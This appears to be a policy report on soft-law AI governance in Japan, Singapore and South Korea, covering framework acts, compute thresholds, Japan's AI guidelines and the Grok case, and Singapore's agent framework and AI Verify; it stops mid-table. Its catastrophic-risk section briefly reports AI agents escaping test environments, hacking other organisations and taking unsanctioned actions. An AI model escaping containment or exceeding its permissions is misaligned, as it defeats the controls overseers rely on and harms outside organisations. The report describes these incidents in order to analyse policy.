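# Soft-law and agile AI governance in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

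## Soft law, agile governance and the risks at issue

Japan, Singapore and South Korea govern artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through published guidelines, testing tools and broad statutes with small penalties or none. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. Singapore has no general AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a framework law with light enforcement, took effect on 22 January 2026. The three governments designed these arrangements largely for everyday uses of AI, whose typical problems are abusive chatbots, faulty credit decisions and faked videos. Critics doubt that these arrangements can do much about far larger dangers from the most advanced models.

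### Soft law and framework acts

Soft law consists of instruments, such as guidelines, standards and codes, that set out substantive expectations which a government cannot directly enforce, as the legal scholar Marchant uses the term in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2026, for example, Singapore's media and communications regulator published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps with little human involvement. The framework recommends that firms give an agent only the access it needs, log its actions and keep a way to reverse them, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026). A firm that ignores this advice breaks no law unless its agent breaches some other statute.

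The standard argument for soft law, described in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), is that a fast-developing technology affects society before governments can protect people through legislation. Officials can rewrite a guideline without going back to parliament. Japanese policy formalizes this approach as agile governance, in which the state sets goals, leaves methods to firms and revises the rules in repeated cycles of evaluation.

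The obvious weakness of soft law is that firms can refuse to follow it. BIICL's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* notes that compliance typically rests on reputation, public scrutiny and a company's internal governance. How much this matters varies by country. Transformer's *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy* groups Singapore with Japan as places where people trust the government and companies tend to cooperate with it. An expert on Japan told Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". This comes from one interview, and the expert's main example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers. The remark is a poor guide to how an AI developer in San Francisco would react to the same guidance.

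A framework act is a statute, so it is hard law in form. It sets principles, creates bodies, imposes a few duties and leaves the detail to decrees and guidelines. Park (2006), in *A Study of Model Legislation*, written for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, identified Japan and South Korea as the countries with a distinct class of laws under this name. Park counted 43 in South Korea by 2006, beginning with a 1966 act on small and medium enterprises. Most organised the work of government and did not directly govern citizens' rights and obligations. They also gave officials wide discretion. Park warned that ministries with rival interests could then fail to agree on the further laws needed to implement a framework act. The study still found that such acts had legal meaning, because they could persuade even where they could not compel.

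The Korean word *gibonbeop* translates as either "basic act" or "framework act", which is why English sources give South Korea's AI law two names. The law is unusual among such acts because it puts some duties directly on companies. For instance, providers must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Japan's 2025 statute, usually called the AI Promotion Act in English, lacks the "basic" title. But Park found that many Korean "promotion" acts have nearly the same contents as framework acts, and that the title depends on the drafters' judgement. By that reasoning, Japan's law also counts as a basic act. It provides for a national AI plan, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that it establishes no fines or criminal penalties for the private sector.

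### Frontier AI and training compute

General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which performs only one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Familiar examples are the leading models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both companies below the frontier. A model stops being frontier AI once better models overtake it.

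A law aimed at the "most capable" models needs a measurable threshold, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and South Korea uses the same figure as one of several criteria for its safety duty.

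The figure is the total number of operations used in a training run. A data centre sustaining 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a policy analysis that is otherwise useful on the law's history, mistakenly gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, which would measure a machine's speed rather than the size of a training run. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP during 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

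Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, which can make it considerably better at hard problems without adding to its training compute.

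### Deployment risk and catastrophic risk

Deployment risk is the risk of error, bias, fraud or leaked data from using an AI system in a particular product or service. Lee recalls the South Korean chatbot iLuda, whose abusive language in 2021 led to its suspension within two weeks of launch. People could see the harm, and suspending one service stopped it. South Korea's AI law addresses cases of this general kind. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) lists healthcare, drinking water and loan decisions among the fields the law singles out for extra care, all of them settings in which people use AI.

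Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or irreversible large-scale harm, for example through AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Biological weapons are the most concrete case. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before releasing them, because they could not rule out through their own testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

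Most of the evidence on catastrophic risk consists of test results and incidents that stopped short of disaster. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The Straits Times reports in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. Schwab and colleagues cite the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs. These incidents happened in tests, before anyone had put the agents to work in a product, so a rule about products in use would not have applied to them.

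The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. A frontier model can help a petty fraudster as well as a weapons programme, and a catastrophe could begin inside an ordinary commercial service. For Schwab and colleagues, the important difference is where a dangerous ability comes from. A model acquires it in training, and every product built on the model inherits it. Because one model serves many purposes, an inspector who examines any single application may never see the ability.

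### What the middle path lies between

The European Union relies on binding law. Its AI Act of 2024 sorts systems by risk, bans some uses outright and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, with fines for those providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must also conduct adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the models misbehave. The United States has no national AI law, and the White House wants light-touch national standards (Chee 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The country relies mainly on companies' own safety policies, lawsuits, state legislatures and voluntary accords with the federal government. Among the states, Colorado enacted AI rules and then cut them back, while California's Senate Bill 53 places duties on frontier developers. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*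 (2025) contrasts European precaution with American "innovation-first" policy, a label that fits federal policy but is much less accurate for California.

The three Asian governments sit between these. They publish frameworks, build test tools and bring firms together, but compel little. Their approaches differ, though. IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* calls South Korea's framework "binding and horizontal" (it applies across sectors) and Japan's "promotional and administrative". Singapore combines voluntary frameworks with the ordinary law of each sector. South Korea's approach therefore looks the most European of the three, but its penalties are much lower. Lee gives a top fine of 30 million won, about US$20,000, against 35 million euros under the EU's act.

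This is not unique to Asia. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law.

### The three countries and their regulators

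Schwab and colleagues estimate that no company headquartered in Japan, Singapore or South Korea had trained a model at the 10²⁶ frontier by 30 July 2026. All three countries are substantial markets for AI and depend on foreign developers for the most capable models. The label of heavy user fits Japan least well. The OECD policy database entry *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilisation of AI-related Technology* (2026) lists delays in domestic development and use of AI among the problems that prompted the Japanese law.

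AI policy across the region reflects a fear of falling behind. The Business Times' *Why Asia-Pacific governments are taking different approaches to sovereign AI* cites market research in which sovereign AI, a country's capacity to build and run its own systems, rose from seventh to second among governments' investment priorities between 2024 and 2025. Japan's stated aim, quoted in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), is to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". South Korea announced 8.6 trillion won (about US$5.7 billion) of research spending on strategic technologies for 2026, according to Lee. Governments that fear falling behind have a clear reason to avoid rules that might drive foreign suppliers away.

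The three countries differ widely in other respects. Japan has about 123 million people, South Korea about 52 million and Singapore about six million. Japan and South Korea have civil-law systems and have long used framework acts, while Singapore inherited English common law and relies on strong sector regulators. Japan's main industrial strengths are cars, machinery and robots. South Korea makes much of the world's computer memory, and companies such as Naver and LG train their own language models, so its government has domestic developers to promote as well as regulate. Singapore is a centre of finance and trade, where the typical firm buys AI from other companies and wants to know whether it works.

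A small number of public bodies recur in everything that follows.

- In Japan, the Cabinet Office coordinates national AI policy. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) jointly issue the AI Guidelines for Business, which help companies to recognise AI risks and take countermeasures voluntarily.
- In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates media and communications and writes the main AI frameworks. With the data protection regulator it launched AI Verify in 2022, a toolkit for checking an AI system against eleven governance principles. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) covers the security of AI systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a handbook on managing AI risk for financial institutions in March 2026.
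- In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) implements the AI Basic Act, under a policy that it calls "minimum regulation".

Each country also has an AI safety institute (AISI), a state-backed body that tests AI models and develops methods of evaluation.

### The question in dispute

Can arrangements designed for harms from AI in use also prevent, detect or limit catastrophic harm from frontier models? To prevent such harm, a government would have to get a developer to change, delay or withhold a dangerous model. To detect it, officials need access to the model or need to be told quickly when something goes wrong. Limiting the damage requires the least cooperation from foreign companies, because banks and power grid operators can strengthen their own defences whatever a developer such as OpenAI decides.

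The governments do not dismiss the danger. On 21 September 2026, Singapore became the only Asian state to join the EU and 19 other countries in calling for control and international oversight of frontier AI. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders. A critic can read his argument as conceding that national frameworks fall short, but it is equally consistent with seeing them as one layer among several.

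Behind the disagreement lies what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Defenders of soft law stress the cost of acting early. Their critics answer that some of the harms at issue would be irreversible. The two sides part on six more specific points:

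1. South Korea has a binding safety duty for models above its compute threshold, but it is unclear whether any existing model meets all the criteria.
2. Voluntary frameworks protect people only so far as firms follow them, and the extent of real compliance is contested.
3. Sandboxes, in which firms try out AI products under supervision or with specialist testers, may reveal little about dangerous abilities in the underlying model.
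4. The safety institutes may lack the staff, computing power and access they would need to evaluate frontier models.
5. Foreign developers want these markets, yet that may give the three governments too little leverage to change how anyone builds a model.
6. Guidelines are quicker to revise than statutes, which helps only if officials revise them as fast as the models improve.

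## Japan: goals set by the state, methods left to firms

Japan's government settled on its approach to AI before it had an AI law. Between 2020 and 2022, a study group at the economy ministry, METI, developed agile governance as a way to govern digital technology in general. METI and the communications ministry, MIC, adopted the idea in the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, and the Cabinet has since made it part of the AI Basic Plans that the AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires.

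### The Governance Innovation reports

The study group started from "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society in which sensors gather data from the physical world, software analyses it and machines act on the results. In its first report, which METI (2020) published in July, the group argued that digital technology would force significant legal reforms. It also suggested that communities might have to take on some of the governing.

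The group defined agile governance a year later in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (METI, 2021). It argued that ordinary regulation assumes rules will achieve their purpose if officials set the right ones in advance and firms follow them. The group gave four reasons to doubt this for digital systems. Rules fall behind changes in society, and outsiders struggle to monitor what a firm's systems are doing. It is often hard to say who should be liable when something goes wrong. National laws also have limited effect on services that cross borders.

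The group's remedy was goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the required result, and government and industry together write standards and guidelines for achieving it. For example, a conventional rule might require a human inspector to visit a chemical plant every month. A goal-based rule would instead require the operator to keep the risk of a leak below a stated level, and would let it use sensors or drones if they worked better.

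METI's group saw good governance as a condition for innovation as much as a check on it. One of its examples was Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2017, Sidewalk Labs announced a plan for a data-driven district in Toronto. Residents objected to how the company would collect and manage their data, and the plan collapsed in May 2020. The group concluded that the plan failed because the company could not show people a reliable way of governing the project.

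Hiroki Habuka, then a METI official, argued for the doctrine in public. He presented a draft of the second report to the Japan Deep Learning Association in February 2021 (JDLA, 2021). In the interview *Governance for Society 5.0* (Governance Matters), he said that Japan needed innovation in governance as well as in technology. In *Roundtable talk in NBL magazine* (SayIt, 2021), a speaker described the new division of labour, in which the government would help others to make rules and would supply basic standards. Businesses would design rules themselves, through self-regulation and the way they build their systems, and citizens would tell both the government and businesses what they value. METI's *Agile Governance Update* (2022) added recent examples of the approach.

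### The agile governance cycle

The cycle has five steps. METI's group meant it for any body that governs something, including a ministry, but that body is usually a firm.

1. The firm analyses its conditions and risks: the technology, the market, the rules that apply and any recent change in them.
2. It sets goals.
3. It designs a system to meet them. "System" here covers staff, internal rules and complaint procedures as well as software.
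4. It operates the system, monitors it with real-time data and tells the people it may affect about its goals, its risks and the remedies on offer.
5. It evaluates the results against the goals.

Two loops follow the evaluation. In the inner loop, a firm that has missed its goals returns to step 3 and redesigns the system. In the outer loop, the firm returns to step 1 and asks whether conditions have changed enough to require revising the goals themselves.

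An imaginary retailer buys software to rank job applicants. Most of its past hires were men, so software trained on its records may favour men, and privacy law limits what the retailer can do with applicants' data. The retailer sets goals of halving the time recruiters spend on first screening and having women pass that screening at no less than 80% of the rate for men. It then designs a system in which the software ranks applicants, a recruiter confirms every rejection, and applicants get an address for complaints. Once the tool is running, the retailer logs each ranking and tells applicants that software is involved.

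When the retailer evaluates the system after three months, screening time has halved, but only 18% of women have passed compared with 30% of men, a ratio of 0.6. This misses its second goal of 80%, so the retailer enters the inner loop, keeping the goal and changing only the design. It discovers that the software marks applicants down for career breaks and has the vendor remove that factor. In the next quarter, 26% of women and 30% of men pass, a ratio of about 0.87.

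A year later the vendor turns the tool into an AI agent that interviews applicants by voice and rejects some of them without a recruiter. The retailer is still meeting both of its goals, so it has no reason to act under the inner loop. But the agent may misunderstand certain accents, and nobody sees its rejections. In the outer loop, which exists for such situations, the retailer analyses its risks again, adds a goal that no applicant should be turned away without human review, and redesigns the system.

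METI's group wanted officials to review laws and guidelines in the same way, asking whether each rule was achieving its aim and, separately, whether the aim still made sense. It also wanted specialised public agencies to decide which problems to leave to law, markets or companies, a task it called "governance of governance".

In the example, the retailer chose the 80% figure, took the measurements and decided what to do about the result. METI's group knew that firms would need a reason to do this honestly. It proposed that they "comply and explain" by describing each stage of the cycle to the people affected. It also wanted the government to reform penalties so that they would depend more on how well a firm had managed its risks and improved its systems, and less on whether harm had occurred.

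### The AI Guidelines for Business

Ordinary Japanese firms encounter this doctrine mainly through the AI Guidelines for Business. MIC and METI published them in April 2024, merging three older sets of guidance, and issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. In the current text, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), MIC and METI justify their choice of soft law with the usual point that legislation lags behind technology. They add that detailed rules of conduct could hold back innovation, and that Japan hopes AI will ease the labour shortage in an ageing country.

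The guidelines sort businesses, and public bodies that use AI, into three roles. A developer builds AI models and systems, a provider turns them into a product or service, and a user uses that service in its business. The guidelines do not cover consumers. One firm can have several roles, and version 1.2 clarifies some unclear cases. According to Oh-Ebashi (2026), a firm that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and sells the resulting system counts as both developer and provider.

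All three roles share ten principles. Seven are for each business to carry out: human-centred use, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three, education, fair competition and innovation, call for work with the rest of society. The ministries then list tasks for each role in their official overview, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026). Applied to the hiring tool, the main ones are these:

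| Role | In the hiring example | What the ministries ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Check the data and the model for bias, keep records for later checks, and tell providers about risks and possible changes in quality |
| Provider | The company that sells the ranking software | Stay within the uses the developer intended, monitor outputs for bias, and be ready to explain faults and past incidents |
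| User | The retailer | Stay within the uses the provider intended, understand how accurate the output is, and answer enquiries |

In one item for users, the ministries ask any business that relies on AI output to help it assess a person, as the retailer does, to apply reasonable human judgement and to account for the result.

A firm that wants to follow the guidelines first works out which roles it has. It then grades each use of AI by how likely and how serious the harm would be, and matches its precautions to the grade. The appendices contain worked examples, checklists and worksheets. For the grading, Oh-Ebashi notes, they refer firms to the European Union's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment software. A Japanese employer may therefore consult European law to decide how careful to be, although the guidelines don't require it to act on what it finds.

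Version 1.2 adds AI agents and physical AI, the ministries' term for systems such as self-driving vehicles and mobile robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. The new risks include unintended actions, more openings for attackers, and mechanisms too complex for people to control easily. The ministries recommend that firms build in points where a person has to decide, and that they give an agent no more access than its task requires. The guidelines also refer developers of the most advanced systems to the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process.

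The ministries revised the text partly because businesses and expert advisers had asked for more concrete advice. According to MIC and METI's briefing *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the advisers also worried about its growing length because local governments and small firms were only starting to use it. The ministries now offer a chatbot and a draft handbook for beginners.

The only warning in the guidelines is that a firm may lose business and find it hard to maintain its value if society judges its efforts inadequate. Enforcement therefore depends on customers, investors and the press, who must first find out about a problem.

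### The AI Promotion Act, article by article

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September that year. Of its 28 articles, only Article 7 effectively addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026).

- Article 7 tells businesses that develop, provide or use AI to try to put it to productive use, and to cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under the Act.
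- Article 13 has the state draw up guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister sits on, adopted them on 19 December 2025. They are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business and address everyone involved with AI, including public bodies.
- Article 16 has the state carry out research and studies. These cover cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and the state can follow them up with guidance, advice and information for the firms concerned.
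- Article 18 requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan.

The Act has no fines and gives officials no power to order a company to change or withdraw a product. Article 7 legally requires companies to cooperate, but the Act specifies no consequence for those that decline.

One Asia Lawyers nevertheless warns its clients not to conclude that they need not act. In the firm's view, the Article 13 guidelines and the AI Guidelines for Business fill the gaps in the Act and set the standard of conduct that companies follow in practice. The firm also expects the arrangement to change and describes the present law as transitional.

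### Article 16 and the Grok case

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to a power of intervention, but its effect depends on how companies respond. For example, in January 2026 users of Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's social network X, were producing large numbers of fake sexual images of real people. On 16 January the Japanese government disclosed that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make immediate improvements. The company had not replied, according to The Star's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the government would consider all options, including legal measures, if nothing improved.

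Bernama reported that the next step might be guidance under the AI law, apparently under Article 16, which provides for it. Officials therefore had three steps available: a private request, then public naming, then formal guidance. Onoda's mention of legal measures suggests she was also thinking of other laws, since the AI Promotion Act offers nothing stronger than guidance.

Grok did change, but the timing makes it hard to credit Japan. The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, said late on Wednesday 14 January that it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. When Onoda spoke two days later, she was still waiting for a reply and calling for improvement. Tokyo's request may have reached xAI before the announcement, so it could have contributed, but several other governments were applying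 pressure in the same weeks.

European authorities had stronger legal powers than Japan's. The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had assessed and reduced risks as EU digital rules require, and that Britain's media regulator investigated under the Online Safety Act. Both sets of rules carry large fines. If xAI was responding to governments at all, it had more reason to worry about the EU and Britain than about Japan.

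This single case is hard to generalize from because X is a foreign company with a combative owner. A Japanese bank or carmaker would probably have answered the Cabinet Office's letter. But the Act also applies to foreign services on the Japanese market, and X had not replied to the government's request by the time the minister made the matter public.

### "Responsible agile governance"

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. The first plan tied Japan's economic recovery to "Trustworthy AI" and had the government lead by example, with a system for 180,000 of its own employees. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps this link between trust and use. It also keeps METI's method, as a repeated cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting in a spirit of "perpetual beta". A beta is a version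 of software released while its makers are still correcting it.

The second plan calls its approach "responsible agile governance" and says it is needed because AI agents have made the risks more complex and more serious. The Cabinet wants three kinds of response to work together. Institutional responses are continual revisions of laws, guidelines and the way officials apply them. Technical responses build controls into the design of AI models and test the models against standards. Organisational management responses are changes inside companies and public bodies, which should track incidents, train staff and make clear who is responsible for what.

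For the hiring agent, ministries would update their guidance on automated rejections. Standards might require the agent to consult a person before rejecting anyone, and the retailer would name the manager responsible for the agent's decisions. METI's reports already contained most of this. The newer element is a focus on the design of the models themselves, on which guidelines for users have little effect.

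The plan's most significant promise is to review the government's systems, including the AI Promotion Act, "proactively and continuously", and to conduct the Act's Article 16 studies in a more agile way. The government gives the emergence of highly capable frontier AI as a reason. Ten months after the Act came fully into force, the Cabinet thus openly acknowledged that it might need to change, but the plan's governance chapter names no amendment and sets no date. To keep the review going, the AI Strategic Headquarters will collect information on incidents and encourage ministries to inspect their own rules voluntarily.

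The plan relies mainly on defence to address the gravest dangers. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, the government will use frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems and will alert infrastructure operators such as banks. It also intends to strengthen Japan's AI safety institute so that the institute can evaluate frontier models. These measures could limit the damage from an AI-aided cyberattack, and the evaluations might give warning of one. None of the measures requires developers to submit a model for testing or delay its release.

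### The case for the design, and its weak point

Defenders make three main arguments. The first, the standard one for soft law, is that rules quickly become outdated. In JDLA (2022), Professor Yanagawa observed that technology was changing faster than the law, partly because legislators knew less about it than the people building it, and that lawmaking in Japan involves many steps. The guidelines support his point to some extent. MIC and METI added advice on AI agents without going to parliament, and a detailed statute from 2024 would probably have contained nothing useful about them.

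But this argument supports keeping methods out of the statute, and METI's group wanted the statute to include goals. A legal duty to ensure that hiring software does not discriminate would become outdated slowly, even as the software's capabilities changed. Agile governance as the group described it was therefore compatible with a stricter law than the one Japan passed.

Defenders also argue that firms know more than the state. METI's group thought corporate systems had become too complex for governments to follow in detail, so firms had to do the governing. This argument is persuasive for the hiring tool, because only the vendor and the retailer have the data to find out why women fail the screening. But an official who cannot follow the system will also struggle to tell a firm that runs the cycle honestly from one that only fills in the checklist. To address this, the group proposed better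 disclosure and suggested that neutral organisations might check the disclosures for accuracy, but the AI Promotion Act does not require such checks.

The argument from existing law is the strongest. MIC and METI remind firms that they must still follow privacy law, intellectual property law and the rules of their own sector. Japan's equal employment law already forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, so the imaginary retailer could not legally ignore the gap between men and women. The lack of fines in the AI Promotion Act therefore matters less than it seems to for harms that existing law already covers.

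This protection depends on another law covering the harm. The second Basic Plan mentions a case where that is in doubt, the use of AI to copy someone's voice without permission. The government plans to issue guidance on how general tort law applies, and will consider whether to amend the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. Until it has done so, a voice actor whose voice is copied faces considerable legal uncertainty.

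Critics object that a duty to cooperate without a penalty only works on companies that are willing to comply. Defenders usually reply that Japanese companies obey their ministries anyway, which may well be true of domestic firms. The government also has some commercial influence, because it buys AI systems and says it will use its purchasing to promote trustworthy ones. Even so, X had not answered the Cabinet Office by 16 January.

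METI's own reports partly support the critics. In 2021 the study group wanted a penalty system that would reward firms for managing risk well, which presupposes penalties for managing it badly. Parliament adopted the group's preference for flexible methods in the AI Promotion Act but left out the penalties. The Act therefore treats a company that ignores the cycle the same as one that runs the whole cycle carefully, although customers, journalists or other laws may still intervene.

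## Singapore: build the tests first, legislate where needed

Japan's AI Promotion Act leaves open who checks a company's claims about its own AI. Singapore's officials have worked mainly on that problem. They have published guidance since 2019 and software for testing AI since 2022. For binding rules on banking, infrastructure and online content, they rely on existing laws and regulators.

### The argument for testing first

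Singapore's officials argue that people and companies will rely on AI only if they trust it, that trust needs evidence, and that producing evidence requires agreed ways to test AI. When Singapore released AI Verify in 2022, officials presented it as a way for companies to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner", according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*. They also described testing AI for trustworthiness as an emerging field.

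This is a reason to delay a general law. Suppose parliament limited how often a bank's chatbot may reveal one customer's data to another. The limit would mean little until testers had agreed which questions to ask, how many times to ask them and what counts as a leak. Legislators who acted before then would have to write a vague rule or choose a number they could not justify.

On 17 September 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, compared AI with civil aviation, as The Straits Times reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She pointed to the thousands of standards and regulations that cover aircraft, airspace and airports. Without these, she argued, neither passengers nor crew would board, and civil aviation would never have grown. She said the safeguards for advanced AI are "still taking shape", so Singapore should build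 them as it adopts the technology.

Teo conceded a lot to people who want stricter rules by comparing AI with aviation. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after an accident. Airlines and manufacturers must comply. Teo wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", but did not say when.

A small country can also rely on foreign regulators more for aviation than for AI. Singapore builds no airliners, so its aviation regulator relies heavily on American and European certification of Boeing and Airbus designs. Nobody issues an equivalent certificate for a frontier model. If Singapore wanted that kind of assurance about one, it would have to test the model itself or find another government that had.

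### The Model AI Governance Frameworks

Singapore's data protection regulator published the first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019. The framework's principles were that companies should make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and put people's interests first. Its most practical part was a method for deciding how much to involve a human. A company estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be, then chose whether a person would make each decision, a person would supervise and step in, or the software would decide alone. For example, an online shop could let software recommend shoes unsupervised, but a hospital would want a doctor to make each diagnosis.

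The second edition, in 2020, added robustness (a system copes with unexpected inputs) and reproducibility (another team can obtain the same results). It also came with a self-assessment guide and examples from companies.

Generative AI complicated this advice because the company selling a product has often built it on someone else's model. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the 2024 framework for generative AI as an expansion of the 2020 one that aims at a broader "trusted ecosystem". The 2024 framework covers nine areas, including incident reporting, independent testing, safety research and ways to trace AI-made content. It also recommends that model developers disclose basic safety information, much as food companies label their products. It addresses companies that train models more directly than any of Singapore's other frameworks,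 but it is only advice.

### Controls on AI agents

The framework for AI agents followed on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), described Singapore's approach as "practical and balanced", with guardrails that leave space for innovation. The media regulator, IMDA, issued version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. This version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds material on the risks that arise when several agents interact, advice on managing changes to a system, and case studies.

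IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it decides what to do, and a company can restrict either. To limit permissions, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding software to written instructions, because an agent told not to delete files may ignore the instruction or be tricked by an attacker into deleting them. If the agent has no permission to delete files, it would first have to find a way around the control. IMDA also advises companies to give every agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

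One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might apply this. Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

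IMDA recommends human approval before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also recommends approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its normal work. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, can weaken these checks. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds, for instance, is probably not reading them. Version 1.5 therefore suggests measuring how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide.

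Before deployment, companies should test whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy and uses the right tools with the right inputs. They should repeat the tests, since the same agent may act differently on the same request. Google and three Singapore government bodies ran such tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and testers checked whether it left out personal details that the application did not need. It included them in a significant number of cases, though IMDA's summary gives no rate. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant or presumed that it had to include everything it had received.

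IMDA advises companies to monitor their agents after deployment, expand their use gradually, and be ready to shut an agent down and switch to a fallback if it seriously malfunctions. GovTech, the government's technology agency, expanded gradually when it introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first it limited them to its own employees and to less sensitive systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It began widening access only after it started building central logging and a list of approved connections.

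Most of this is sensible advice for a company using any agent, including one built on a frontier model. But access controls work only if the agent cannot defeat them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of their testing environment. IMDA also lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That is reasonable when the organisation would bear most of the loss itself, but much less so when a failure could spread to other companies or the public, because the organisation then has too little reason to be careful.

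### How AI Verify works

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit maintained by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. A company can run the toolkit on its own computers, so it does not have to hand over its model or data. The assessment combines process checks, which look at how the company manages a system, with technical tests, which measure how the system behaves.

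The process checks cover eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight and wider social benefit. The current version, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has 106 checks, from one for explainability to seventeen for safety. Each check links a principle to an outcome, a process for achieving it and evidence that the company carried out the process. For transparency, one outcome is that users know the purpose and limits of a system. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. A company can pass this check with a well-written policy that its staff ignore, although an outside auditor could use the same checklist to question the staff.

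For the technical tests, the company loads its model file and test data. The toolkit feeds inputs to the model and examines the outputs without inspecting the model's internal workings, a method that AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* calls black-box testing. The original tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), they supported supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. A typical example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay.

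For example, a bank could use AI Verify to test a loan-approval model for fairness between men and women. The bank would take the records of 2,000 past borrowers, hide whether they repaid, and record which borrowers the model would approve.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 900 |
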